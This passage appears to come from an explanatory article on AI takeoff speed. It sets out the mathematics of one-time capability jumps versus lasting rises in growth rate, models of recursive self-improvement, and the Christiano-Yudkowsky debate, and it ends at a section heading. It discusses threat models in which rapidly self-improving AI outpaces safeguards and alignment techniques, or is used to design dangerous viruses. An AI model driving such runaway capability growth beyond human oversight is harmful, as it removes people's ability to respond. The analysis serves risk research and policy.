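# Lasting rises in growth rate versus one-time jumps in AI takeoff speed

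## Levels, growth rates and takeoff speed

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability, or from large economic effects, to far beyond that point. Takeoff speed is how quickly they get there. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that automating the rest of the research might produce years of progress in months.

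AI capabilities could jump once and then carry on improving at their old pace, or they could start improving faster and keep doing so. The claim at issue is that a lasting rise in the growth rate matters more for takeoff speed than a one-time jump, however striking the jump looks when it happens.

### Levels, growth rates and doubling times

A level is how much of something there is at a given moment, such as the number of people in a country or the computing power a dollar buys. A growth rate is the proportional increase in that level per unit of time. Growth at a constant rate is exponential even when it is slow, though in everyday speech people use "exponential" to mean "very fast". A population that grows by 0.01% every year is growing exponentially, as is one that grows by 2%, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The World’s Population Hasn’t Grown Exponentially for at Least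 Half a Century*. The same article reports that world population has grown in roughly a straight line for fifty years, which means its growth rate has been falling.

People often express a constant growth rate as a doubling time. A quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, while one growing at 100% a year doubles every year.

| Year | Level | Gain over the previous year | Doublings since the start |
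|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 5 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 6 |

On an ordinary graph, this series looks flat at first and then shoots up. It would look that way wherever the graph ended, so the upward bend doesn't show that the growth rate has changed. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as the distance from 32 to 64. Height on this scale corresponds to the last column of the table, and exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.

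A level jump is a one-time gain, after which progress continues at the old rate. A rate change alters how fast the quantity grows. The next table shows the effect of each if it happens in year 2. The jump multiplies the level by four, while the rate change cuts the doubling time from a year to six months.

| Year | Nothing happens | Level jump in year 2 | Rate change from year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
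| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 128 | 256 |
| 6 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 128 | 512 | 4,096 |

After the jump, the series stays exactly two years ahead of its old schedule. Someone who began measuring in year 3 would see it doubling yearly, as it always had. On a logarithmic graph, the jump is a vertical step between two parallel lines. The rate change is a kink where the line doesn't move in year 2 itself but is steeper from then on. Anyone who cared only about year 3 would find the jump more important, but the two series meet in year 4. The numbers in this example are arbitrary, and a simple formula gives the crossing point for any size of jump and any new rate.

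In year 3, the level in the table's last column is 16, where the old trend would have given 8. A one-time doubling would also have produced 16, so an observer needs later measurements to tell a one-time jump from a lasting rise in the growth rate.

A rate change may also be temporary. If, after year 4, the doubling time returned to one year, the last column would continue 128, 256, 512, the same values as in the level-jump column. A temporary burst of faster growth produces the same lead as a jump, but over a longer time. The claim about takeoff therefore concerns sustained rate changes, meaning those that last for the whole period under discussion.

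### When the growth rate keeps rising

If the growth rate changes only once, growth is exponential both before and after the change. In superexponential growth, the rate keeps rising, so doubling times shrink. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells a toy example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems do all the research needed to double the speed of the computers they run on. Each doubling makes the AI systems work twice as fast, which halves the time until the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the formula gives an infinite computer speed.

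Economists often write such processes as dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the level, dA/dt is its increase per unit of time, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly the level affects its own increase. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of kA^(p−1). When p equals 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. When p is between 0 and 1, the level still rises, but its growth rate falls. When p is above 1, the growth rate rises with the level and growth is hyperbolic, so the formula gives an infinite level at a finite date. In Solomonoff's example, p equals 2.

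The world economy appears to have grown hyperbolically over the long run. In *Historical economic growth trends*, AI Impacts, a research group that looks to history for evidence about future AI, compared the size of the economy with its growth. When the economy doubled in size, the amount it added each year roughly tripled. Under exponential growth, that amount would only have doubled.

Superexponential growth does not always reach infinity at a finite date. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log A, whose solution eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that growth hits some limit first, much as a spreading disease runs out of people to infect, and that the hyperbola describes only part of the growth. That part could still cover a very large range of ability.

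### Smooth or abrupt, slow or fast

Definitions of takeoff speed use different start and end points. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy concentrates on an earlier period, between AI that is hugely consequential but still below human level and AI at human level, because he thinks people disagree more about how long this period will last. He measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

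That definition concerns what AI "could" do. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson separates the growth of capabilities from the growth of AI's impact on a particular domain, which depends much more on deployment decisions and on bottlenecks outside AI. Takeoff speed also differs from AI timelines, since a takeoff could begin in thirty years and last only a month. According to CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, timelines concern when advanced AI might arrive, and takeoff speed concerns what happens afterwards.

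A takeoff's smoothness is separate from its speed. A takeoff is smooth, or continuous, if it makes no large leap over the preceding trend, and fast if it takes little calendar time. The climb from human-level ability to a thousand times that level, which is about ten doublings, can illustrate each combination of smooth or abrupt and fast or slow.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth** | Ability doubles every two years throughout. The climb takes twenty years and each new system is about as good as people expected. | The first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months. No single system is far ahead of the one before, but the climb is over within two years. |
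| **Abrupt** | A missing component turns a weak system into a human-level one overnight. Ability then doubles every two years, and the climb still takes twenty years. | The same overnight leap occurs, and the new system then designs its successors, with a doubling every week. The climb takes ten weeks. |

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) suggests whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, as a likely case of a missing component, because an emulation that is 99% complete presumably has far less than 99% of a brain's abilities.

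They also summarise the views of some well-known participants in the debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects both a leap and explosive growth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects explosive growth but no leap, with the world economy going through complete doublings of about a year on the way. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither a leap nor an explosion, but foresees an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. A sceptic would put the doubling time at years or longer. None of the four belongs in the abrupt-and-slow cell. *Modelling Continuous Progress* similarly observes that almost everyone in the debate expects very fast progress after human-level AI, and that the main disagreement is over whether it will come suddenly.

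Hanson's position illustrates that the shape of a growth curve doesn't determine its speed. An economy that keeps doubling every month is growing exponentially, and by any ordinary standard it is growing extremely fast. The common shortcut of inferring speed from shape can therefore mislead. CeSIA, for example, associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth and fast takeoff with superexponential growth.

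The vocabulary has made this harder to follow. "Slow takeoff" came to mean "smooth takeoff", apparently through Christiano, who defines it by how quickly world output doubles. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that policymakers will take the phrase to mean that they have plenty of time, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. It also argues that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time, because people would start using AI for AI development earlier. Several commenters objected that this confuses how soon a takeoff comes with how long it lasts. They have a point, since much of the argument is about an earlier arrival. Others thought any pair of opposites was too crude and preferred to name two milestones and state the number of years between them.

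Whether growth counts as smooth also depends on the trend it is compared with. World output over the past 10,000 years roughly fits a single hyperbolic curve, and the industrial revolution continues that curve but breaks sharply from the growth of the preceding millennia. *Modelling Continuous Progress* uses this example to show that the same history can count as continuous or discontinuous. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how far progress exceeds what the past trend predicted, expressed in years of progress at the past rate, and uses judgement to decide what the past trend was. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do what people can), a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step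 would be only a little faster than the last. But if the growth rate rose fast enough, the loop could look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

### Why the difference matters

A level jump is dangerous because safeguards are designed for the systems that existed before it. According to the post *takes on takeoff*, a jump may make alignment techniques, the methods for making AI systems do what people intend, stop working. Earlier research may not carry over, and there may be little or no time between a warning incident and catastrophe. Some proposed techniques use one generation of AI to help make the next one safe. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that this works better if the gap between generations is small, even when the takeoff is fairly fast. Smoothness therefore matters separately from speed, and a level jump could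 be very dangerous even if it did little to shorten the takeoff.

Faster AI progress leaves less time to respond. Suppose a government needs two years to write a law and put it into effect. If AI ability doubles yearly, the systems are four times as capable when the law takes effect as when drafting began. If it doubles every six months, they are sixteen times as capable, and their ability grows sixteenfold again while the government prepares the next law. Chan and colleagues add that some defences cannot speed up along with the threats. AI might accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time.

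The two concerns also call for watching different signs. Someone worried about level jumps would look for a single system far above the trend and want to test each new system before its release, while someone worried about rate changes would track doubling times and whatever might be shortening them. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and how quickly algorithmic efficiency (how much a given amount of computing power can achieve) is improving. Much of this information exists only inside the companies, which use their newest systems internally first. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the same paper, recommends a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, among other policies. Such a limit applies to the growth rate and would do little about an unforeseen jump in level.

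Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Mathematics can show what follows from a jump or a rate change of a given size, but not whether either will happen. The takeoff debate gives reasons to expect one or the other. Case studies of past technologies and data on world output give some idea of how often each has occurred and how long faster growth tends to last. Researchers use models of automated research to study when a research feedback loop would keep accelerating or die away. The most direct evidence comes from trends in AI capability and AI companies' measurements of their own research, but these records cover only a few years, and the companies' figures are largely self-reported.

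## The mathematics of jumps and rate changes

Suppose that a quantity starts at a level A₀ and grows at a constant rate g, so that after t years it has reached A₀e^(gt). A jump by a factor J turns this into J·A₀e^(gt), and a lasting rise of d in the growth rate turns it into A₀e^((g+d)t). If both happen at the same moment, the two paths meet when e^(dt) = J. That happens after

t = ln(J)/d years.

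The jump is ahead until then. Afterwards the rate change is ahead, and its lead grows exponentially. Neither the starting level nor the old growth rate appears in the result. (This derivation, like the others below that carry no source's name, is original and does not come from the literature, but it needs nothing beyond school mathematics.)

The formula is easier to use in doublings. A tenfold jump equals about 3.3 doublings. If a quantity doubles every year, halving its doubling time adds one doubling a year, so the faster path catches up with the path that jumped after about 3.3 years. By then both have reached a hundred times the starting level. The next table shows the years to crossover for other cases, all with an initial doubling time of one year.

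| Size of jump | Doubling time falls to 9 months | Doubling time falls to 6 months | Doubling time falls to 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 times | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 times | 19.9 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 times | 29.9 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

Squaring the size of a one-time jump only doubles the time a faster-growing path needs to overtake it. If the doubling time fell from twelve months to six, the faster path would overtake even a millionfold jump within twenty years. If it fell only to eleven months, the faster path would need more than 36 years to overtake a tenfold jump.

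Whether a jump or a rate change saves more time also depends on the total growth required. At one doubling a year, thousandfold growth takes ten years. A tenfold jump along the way cuts this to 6.6 years, while halving the doubling time from the start cuts it to five. For tenfold growth, the jump gets there at once, while the faster growth rate takes 1.7 years. With these numbers, the rate change saves more time whenever the total growth exceeds a hundredfold.

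The timing of the jump also matters. If it comes before the climb begins, the climb starts 3.3 years earlier but still takes ten years, so the jump changes the timeline but not the takeoff speed. A lasting rise in the growth rate before the climb shortens the climb.

### What fades and what persists

Whether the effect of a jump fades with time depends on the measure and the kind of growth.

If a quantity that grows by 10 a year jumps from 100 to 150, it is immediately 1.5 times as high as it would have been. Twenty years later it stands at 350 instead of 300, or 1.17 times as high. Under linear growth, the ratio to the old path shrinks towards 1, but the gap stays at 50 and the lead stays at five years.

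Under exponential growth, a tenfold jump leaves the quantity at ten times what it would otherwise have been, for as long as the growth rate stays the same. But the jump's share of the total gain, measured in doublings, falls over time. A tenfold jump is about 3.3 doublings, so after 3.3 years of yearly doubling it accounts for half of all the doublings since just before it happened. After ten years it accounts for a quarter, and after thirty for a tenth.

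The lead in years also stays constant, at 3.3 years, unless the growth rate changes later. Suppose that two years after the jump, an outside event, such as a new source of cheap chips, halves the doubling time on both paths. The ratio between the paths is still ten, but tenfold growth now takes only 1.7 years, so the lead shrinks to 1.7 years. If the doubling time fell to a month, the lead would be 3.3 months.

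The result is quite different if growth speeds up at a certain level instead of on a certain date. The path with the jump then reaches that level 3.3 years sooner and grows at two doublings a year while the old path is still growing at one. By the time the old path speeds up too, the ratio between the two paths has risen from ten to a hundred, and the lead is still 3.3 years. So whether later acceleration makes an early jump unimportant depends on what causes the acceleration.

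| Growth after the jump | Ratio to the old path | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Shrinks towards 1 | Constant |
| Exponential at an unchanged rate | Constant | Constant |
| Exponential, speeding up on a fixed date | Constant | Shrinks |
| Exponential, speeding up at a fixed level | Grows, then constant | Constant |
| Growth rate rises continuously with the level | Grows | Constant |

The lead stays constant in most of these rows because, where growth depends only on the current level, a jump moves the quantity further along the same path, so it reaches each later level earlier by the same amount of time. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord calls such a shift an "advancement" and contrasts it with a "speed-up", which compresses the whole future path. A 1% speed-up achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so the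 time it saves keeps growing.

### Temporary accelerations and thresholds

Raising the growth rate by d for T years has the same lasting effect as a jump by a factor of e^(dT). The crossover formula therefore also gives how long an acceleration must last to match a jump. A halved doubling time must last 3.3 years to match a tenfold jump, and never catches up if it ends sooner.

A rise in the growth rate can also add less than a one-time jump even if it never fully fades. Suppose a quantity that doubles every year starts doubling every six months, but the extra growth, at first one doubling a year, declines continuously, halving each year. The quantity always grows faster than it did before, but the extra growth adds up to only about 1.4 doublings, or a factor of about 2.7, so this path would never overtake a tenfold jump.

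The Egyptian pyramids show how a temporary acceleration can look like a jump. The Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, stood far above the previous trend in the height of structures. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, the more basic event seems to have been a change in the growth rate, which began with Djoser's pyramid and continued with several taller ones. The faster growth then ended, and nobody built anything taller than the tallest of these pyramids for nearly four thousand years. Over that longer period, the acceleration produced only a gain in level.

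Bringing forward an acceleration that would have happened anyway has the same limited effect. If a one-year doubling time was going to halve in two years but halves today instead, the quantity gains two extra doublings. After those two years, it stays four times as large as it would have been, which is a lead of one year at the new pace. Ord thinks this probably describes the agricultural revolution. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so an earlier start in one of them would have hastened a change that was coming anyway.

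The crossover matters less when something important happens before it. If a task requires eight times the present level of ability, a tenfold jump makes it possible immediately, a halved doubling time makes it possible in a year and a half, and the old trend makes it possible in three years. If that task is designing a dangerous virus, the jump brings the danger a year and a half sooner than the faster growth does, even though the faster-growing system would have been more capable later on.

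Whether growth looks steady or jumpy depends on the time scale. Capability that doubles yearly on average may improve by 6% every month or leap tenfold every 3.3 years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random times and each multiply capability by some factor. If the factor is always the same, the average growth rate is the arrival rate of improvements times the logarithm of that factor. In this model, a rate change means that improvements have become more frequent or larger. One unusually large improvement is a level jump if the improvements after it are no larger or more frequent than those before it.

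### A jump in research speed

The same event can be a one-time jump in one quantity and a lasting change in the growth rate of another. Suppose that an AI company's systems double in ability every year, and that a new research tool permanently doubles the speed at which its staff work. Research speed jumps once and then stays flat. If each unit of research still yields the same proportional improvement, ability doubles every six months from then on. Anyone who says that AI progress has "jumped" therefore needs to specify whether they mean research speed or ability.

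Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, distinguish between the initial speed-up, as AI takes over research from people, and any acceleration that follows. They report estimates that progress in AI software would initially become 2 to 20 times faster, but call these estimates very speculative. If capability starts out doubling every year, a twofold speed-up overtakes a one-time tenfold jump in capability after 3.3 years, and a twentyfold speed-up does so in about two months.

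Davidson and colleagues also think that the transition to AI-driven research could take anywhere from months to decades. A gradual transition delays the crossover. The delay is half the transition's length if research speed rises evenly and the transition ends before the crossover. For example, a twofold speed-up that took four years to arrive would overtake the tenfold jump after 5.3 years instead of 3.3.

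A higher research speed could be dangerous even without further acceleration. Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring as much progress as a decade of research at the human pace.

All this assumes that a unit of research keeps yielding the same proportional gain. If ideas get harder to find, long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, so a one-time rise in effort eventually raises only the level of technology, not its growth rate. The research equation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has this property. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), more effective AI permanently raises growth only in the special case where ideas don't get harder to find.

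### Jumps under feedback

If AI systems do the research, a jump in their capability also raises the speed of research, which in turn raises the growth rate of capability. The contrast between jumps and rate changes then begins to blur. To see how far, write the exponent in the growth equation as 1 + p, so that p = 0 is the exponential case:

dA/dt = a·A^(1+p).

The growth rate is a·A^p. Doubling the coefficient a has the same effect as running the clock twice as fast. Solomonoff's self-improving computers have p = 1.

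To find the time left before the formula gives an infinite level, note that each small gain dA takes a time of dA/(a·A^(1+p)). Adding up these times from the present level to infinity gives

time left = A^(−p)/(a·p).

Li and colleagues obtain the same expression with different letters. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derive it as an upper limit on the time left when growth is at least as fast as the equation requires. They also prove that no blow-up occurs if the whole exponent is 1 or less and *a* stays bounded.

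A jump by a factor J multiplies the time left by J^(−p), and so does multiplying a by J^p. For example, when p is 0.5, a fourfold jump halves the time left, as does doubling a. The increase in a that matches a given jump depends strongly on p.

| p | Increase in a that matches a tenfold jump | Jump that matches a doubling of a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 1,024 times |
| 0.39 | 2.5 times | 5.9 times |
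| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 2 times |

A jump barely raises the growth rate when feedback is weak, and one-time jumps differ from lasting rises in the growth rate almost as sharply as they do under exponential growth. With strong feedback, a jump saves a lot of time because it skips the slowest part of the growth. In Solomonoff's example, a jump that supplied the first doubling would cut the wait from four years to two.

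The crossover formula can now fail altogether. Under this equation, the growth rate is 1/(p × time left), so two paths with the same time left grow at the same rate. If one path got there through a fourfold jump and the other through a rate change, the first stays at four times the level of the second. A rate change overtakes a jump only if it multiplies a by more than J^p.

For example, with p = 0.5 and an initial growth rate equivalent to a yearly doubling, the blow-up comes after 2.9 years. A 50% increase in the growth rate would overtake a fourfold jump after four years without feedback, but never with feedback, because the path with the jump blows up after 1.4 years and the other after 1.9. Tripling a would overtake the jump after about nine months, even with feedback.

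This applies only to a jump in the abilities that drive research. A system that suddenly became much better at chess wouldn't design its successor any faster.

Li and colleagues use p = 0.39 for illustration, based on central estimates by Chan and colleagues. With a starting growth rate equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after 16.65 months. By the formula above, a tenfold jump would shorten this to 6.8 months, and doubling a would shorten it to 8.3 months. Li and colleagues warn that such dates are not forecasts. "Doubling time" is also ambiguous when the growth rate keeps rising. At that starting rate, the first doubling takes only 3.94 months, because growth speeds up along the way. If the first doubling instead takes the full 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after 19 months.

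It is unclear whether p is above 0 in AI research today. A back-of-the-envelope calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines the threshold by the ratio of how much improvements in AI raise research productivity to how quickly further research gets harder. Above a ratio of 1, the effect of a small improvement compounds from one development cycle to the next. Below 1, the effect weakens, and a jump becomes proportionally smaller over time, much as it does under linear growth.

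In Burtsev's basic model, more computing power, money or researchers can speed up progress without changing this ratio, in which case a changes but p does not. A change in p can matter more when the level has far to rise. Exponential growth that doubles the level every year takes twenty years to multiply it by a million. Raising p from 0 to 0.1, with the same initial growth rate, cuts this to eleven years.

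The blow-up is not a literal forecast. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed long before that date. In AI research, time lags would prevent a blow-up even if the feedback were strong. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in further research rules one out in their model, and Ord reaches the same result.

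This objection has little effect on the comparison between jumps and rate changes, because the comparison doesn't depend on the final moments of the climb. With p = 0.5, the first thousandfold increase takes 97% of the time the formula gives for the entire climb. A fourfold jump cuts the time to reach that level from 2.8 years to 1.35, and doubling a cuts it to 1.4.

Feedback may also stop raising the growth rate well before capability reaches its limit. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while each round of improvement took less time than the last, settle into a much faster exponential once that time reached a minimum, and then level off at a ceiling. The simple crossover formula would apply again during the fast exponential phase. In the end, a jump or a rate change would affect only how soon capability reached the ceiling, unless it had also raised the ceiling.

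### Dependence on the scale of measurement

A cube whose sides double in length every year doubles in volume every four months. Both rates describe the same growth. The table applies the same idea to a quantity A that doubles yearly.

| Year | A | log₂ A | A³ | 2^A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 512 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4,096 | 65,536 |

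The same growth is linear on the logarithmic scale, a faster exponential on the cubed scale, and superexponential on the last scale, so whether it is exponential or accelerating depends on the measure.

Intelligence lacks the natural unit that physical quantities usually have. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which people often describe as improving linearly because their Elo ratings rise in roughly a straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar point about effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Exponential growth in effective compute may produce linear or exponential growth in capability, or anything in between, and the same uncertainty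 applies to any index of AI capability.

The choice of zero point can also make exponential growth look superexponential. Adding 5 to every value of A in the table makes the series start at 6. Its first doubling then takes 2.8 years, its second 1.4 and its third 1.2, although A still doubles once a year. The feedback exponent is 1 for A, but for A plus 5 it starts at 6 and falls towards 1. This contradicts Jafari and colleagues, who propose monitoring the exponent by estimating it from measured progress and state that the estimate doesn't depend on such changes of scale. Their conclusion about whether a blow-up happens still holds when a constant is added.

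*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) defines superexponential growth as growth with a positive third derivative, meaning that the acceleration is itself increasing. Ordinary exponential growth also meets this condition. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative doesn't guarantee shrinking doubling times. A test for a rate change therefore has to measure the proportional growth rate.

Whether growth goes to infinity at a finite date depends less on the measure. Ord points out that if A grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. The exceptions are measures that go to infinity when nothing infinite has happened. A system that gets 99% of tasks right makes, on average, one mistake per hundred tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right makes one per thousand. As accuracy approaches 100%, the average number of tasks between mistakes goes to infinity, but the system only becomes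 perfect at that kind of task.

A true jump is harder to create or remove by changing the scale. If the level rises instantly on one scale, it also does so on every scale that rises continuously with the original. Only the size of the jump differs, so a fourfold jump in A is two points on a base-2 logarithmic scale and a 64-fold jump on the cubed scale. An abrupt change in growth rate also survives a smooth change of scale, as a kink in the curve, whereas gradual accelerations depend on the scale. A scale with a step built into it can still produce a false jump, as when the pass mark on a test is 50 and a system improves from 49 to 51.

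The crossover date, when the faster-growing path overtakes the jump, is also the same on any scale that ranks systems in the same order. So is the number of years the jump puts the quantity ahead of its old path, if that path is known. In practice, people have to extrapolate the old path, and the number of years depends on the curve they choose. AI Impacts (2015) compared the *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, with the earlier growth of Royal Navy warships. The ship was around 400 years ahead of its time on an exponential trend, but 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic one.

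## The argument that smooth progress can be fast, and the case for jumps

Mathematics can't settle whether AI will jump, accelerate or do neither, so people in the takeoff debate argue from the history of technology and the nature of intelligence. The best-known case for smooth progress is Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a jump, answered it line by line three years later and then debated Christiano directly. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published a transcript of both.

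### Christiano's argument and his test

Christiano observes that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first, because engineers who can build something this year could probably have built a cruder form of it last year. He claims that AI slightly less capable than an incredibly intelligent system would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. This weaker AI would be worth a lot of money, so companies would build it as soon as they could. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. Economic growth would pass through something like 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%.

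The argument depends mostly on the claim about nearly equal effects. Yudkowsky accepts that cruder versions come first but thinks they may be useless.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the current doubling time at about 25 years.

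| Time for output to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Suppose that growth keeps speeding up and one doubling takes exactly four years. The takeoff counts as slow if the next doubling takes at least a year. In the equation dA/dt = a·A^(1+p), this means p is at most 2.

That allows extremely fast growth. In the long-run data from AI Impacts, each doubling of the economy took about two-thirds as long as the one before. If that pattern continued from a four-year doubling, output would grow a thousandfold within twelve years, compared with 234 years at 3% annual growth. In the fastest case that still passes Christiano's test, the doublings take four years, one year, three months and so on, and output grows a thousandfold in five years and four months.

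The test does not distinguish a one-time jump in output from a change in its growth rate. A takeoff would count as fast if output doubled overnight and then went back to growing at 3% a year. It would also count as fast if growth rose overnight from 3% to 100% a year, with no jump in output. Yet the one-time doubling would put the world only 23 years ahead of its old path, while the higher growth rate would multiply output a thousandfold in a decade.

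### How a "slow" takeoff could come sooner

According to Christiano, slower takeoff means faster progress. If two histories reach superintelligence at the same time, AI has a larger effect sooner in the one with the slower takeoff, because weaker AI has already changed the world before superintelligence arrives.

Raymond Arnold argues in *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* that a smooth takeoff could also make superintelligence arrive sooner. Suppose the remaining research would take ten years at today's pace, with AI contributing nothing until the end. If AI assistance instead doubles the speed of research every two years, starting now, the same work takes about 4.3 years.

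Yudkowsky calls Christiano's phrasing disingenuous. He argues that the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable depends on how intelligence scales, so it isn't fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually think AI's large effects are further away than he does. The ten-year example has the same weakness, because it assumes both histories require the same amount of research. If one insight could replace most of that work, the abrupt takeoff might come first.

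Some of the confusion over the word "slow" arises because Christiano expected takeoff to be both smooth and late. But a late takeoff can also be short. Suppose superintelligence needs three times as much computing power as the first AI that transforms the economy, and companies triple their computing power every year. Progress is then smooth and the takeoff lasts one year, but it could still be decades away.

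### Continuous but fast

Smooth progress has sometimes been very fast. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, gives the example of generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. In 2014 they produced crude black-and-white faces, and by late 2018 their faces were nearly photorealistic. Each project improved a little on the last and used more computing power, and none leapt ahead of the others.

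Barnett nevertheless thinks that calendar time matters less than whether a single project breaks away from the trend. If each system is only slightly more capable than those before it, people can find and correct a dangerous one much as they would deal with a bad product launch. This is a serious argument against treating growth rates as the main concern. But people need time to notice, understand and fix a fault, and they would have far less time if capability doubled every few weeks.

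Tom Davidson forecast that the step from 20% automation to full automation would take roughly three years. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares this kind of continuous takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest. Each point on the mountain's face is only slightly higher or lower than the points around it, but skiing down it would still be dangerous.

Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that an AI company that could replace all its staff with AI might multiply its workforce by 100,000. If those systems worked on AI research, they might produce vastly superhuman successors in under a year. How much faster AI capability would grow depends on what the extra workers could achieve with the same computers.

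In a comment that Alexander quotes, Arnold argues that a smooth takeoff could be more frightening than a sudden one, because partial changes would keep upsetting any careful plan. Simpler AI systems might also kill everyone before self-improving ones arrived, and people who had dealt with the simpler systems would still need a plan for the self-improving ones.

### When AI output overtakes human output

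Steady growth in AI can abruptly raise the growth rate of the whole economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides output into the part AI drives and the part everything else drives. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely affects the total.

Christiano replied with a simple calculation, which assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy comes when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. The economy will already have doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

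The next table extends his example to tenfold yearly growth. Human output is 100 in year 0 and grows by 3% a year. Each growth figure covers the year ending at the date shown.

| Year | AI output, tripling yearly | Growth of total output | AI output, growing tenfold yearly | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | 6% | 0.1 | 3% |
| −2 | 11 | 11% | 1 | 4% |
| −1 | 33 | 24% | 10 | 12% |
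| 0 | 100 | 53% | 100 | 87% |
| 1 | 300 | 102% | 1,000 | 452% |

With tenfold growth, the first one-year doubling begins shortly after year −1. By then, total output has risen only about a quarter over four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. But AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases, with no jump. Total growth speeds up because AI, the faster-growing part, becomes a larger share of output. A sharp rise in economic growth would therefore not show that AI progress had sped up.

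Christiano thought AI's economic output was already more than tripling each year when he made this calculation. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of that probability was on cases close to the boundary, and he gave less than 10% to a truly sudden takeoff.

He also listed reasons why the real economy would differ from his example. People and AI will probably complement each other to some extent, which would spread AI's effect over a longer period. Research also needs computers and experiments, which grow more slowly than the supply of AI workers. But most AI systems might work on AI research, whereas very few people do, so AI progress could speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. Christiano concluded that the takeoff would probably be fast by some measures of output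 and might be slow by others, depending on how one values AI research.

### Chimpanzees and humans

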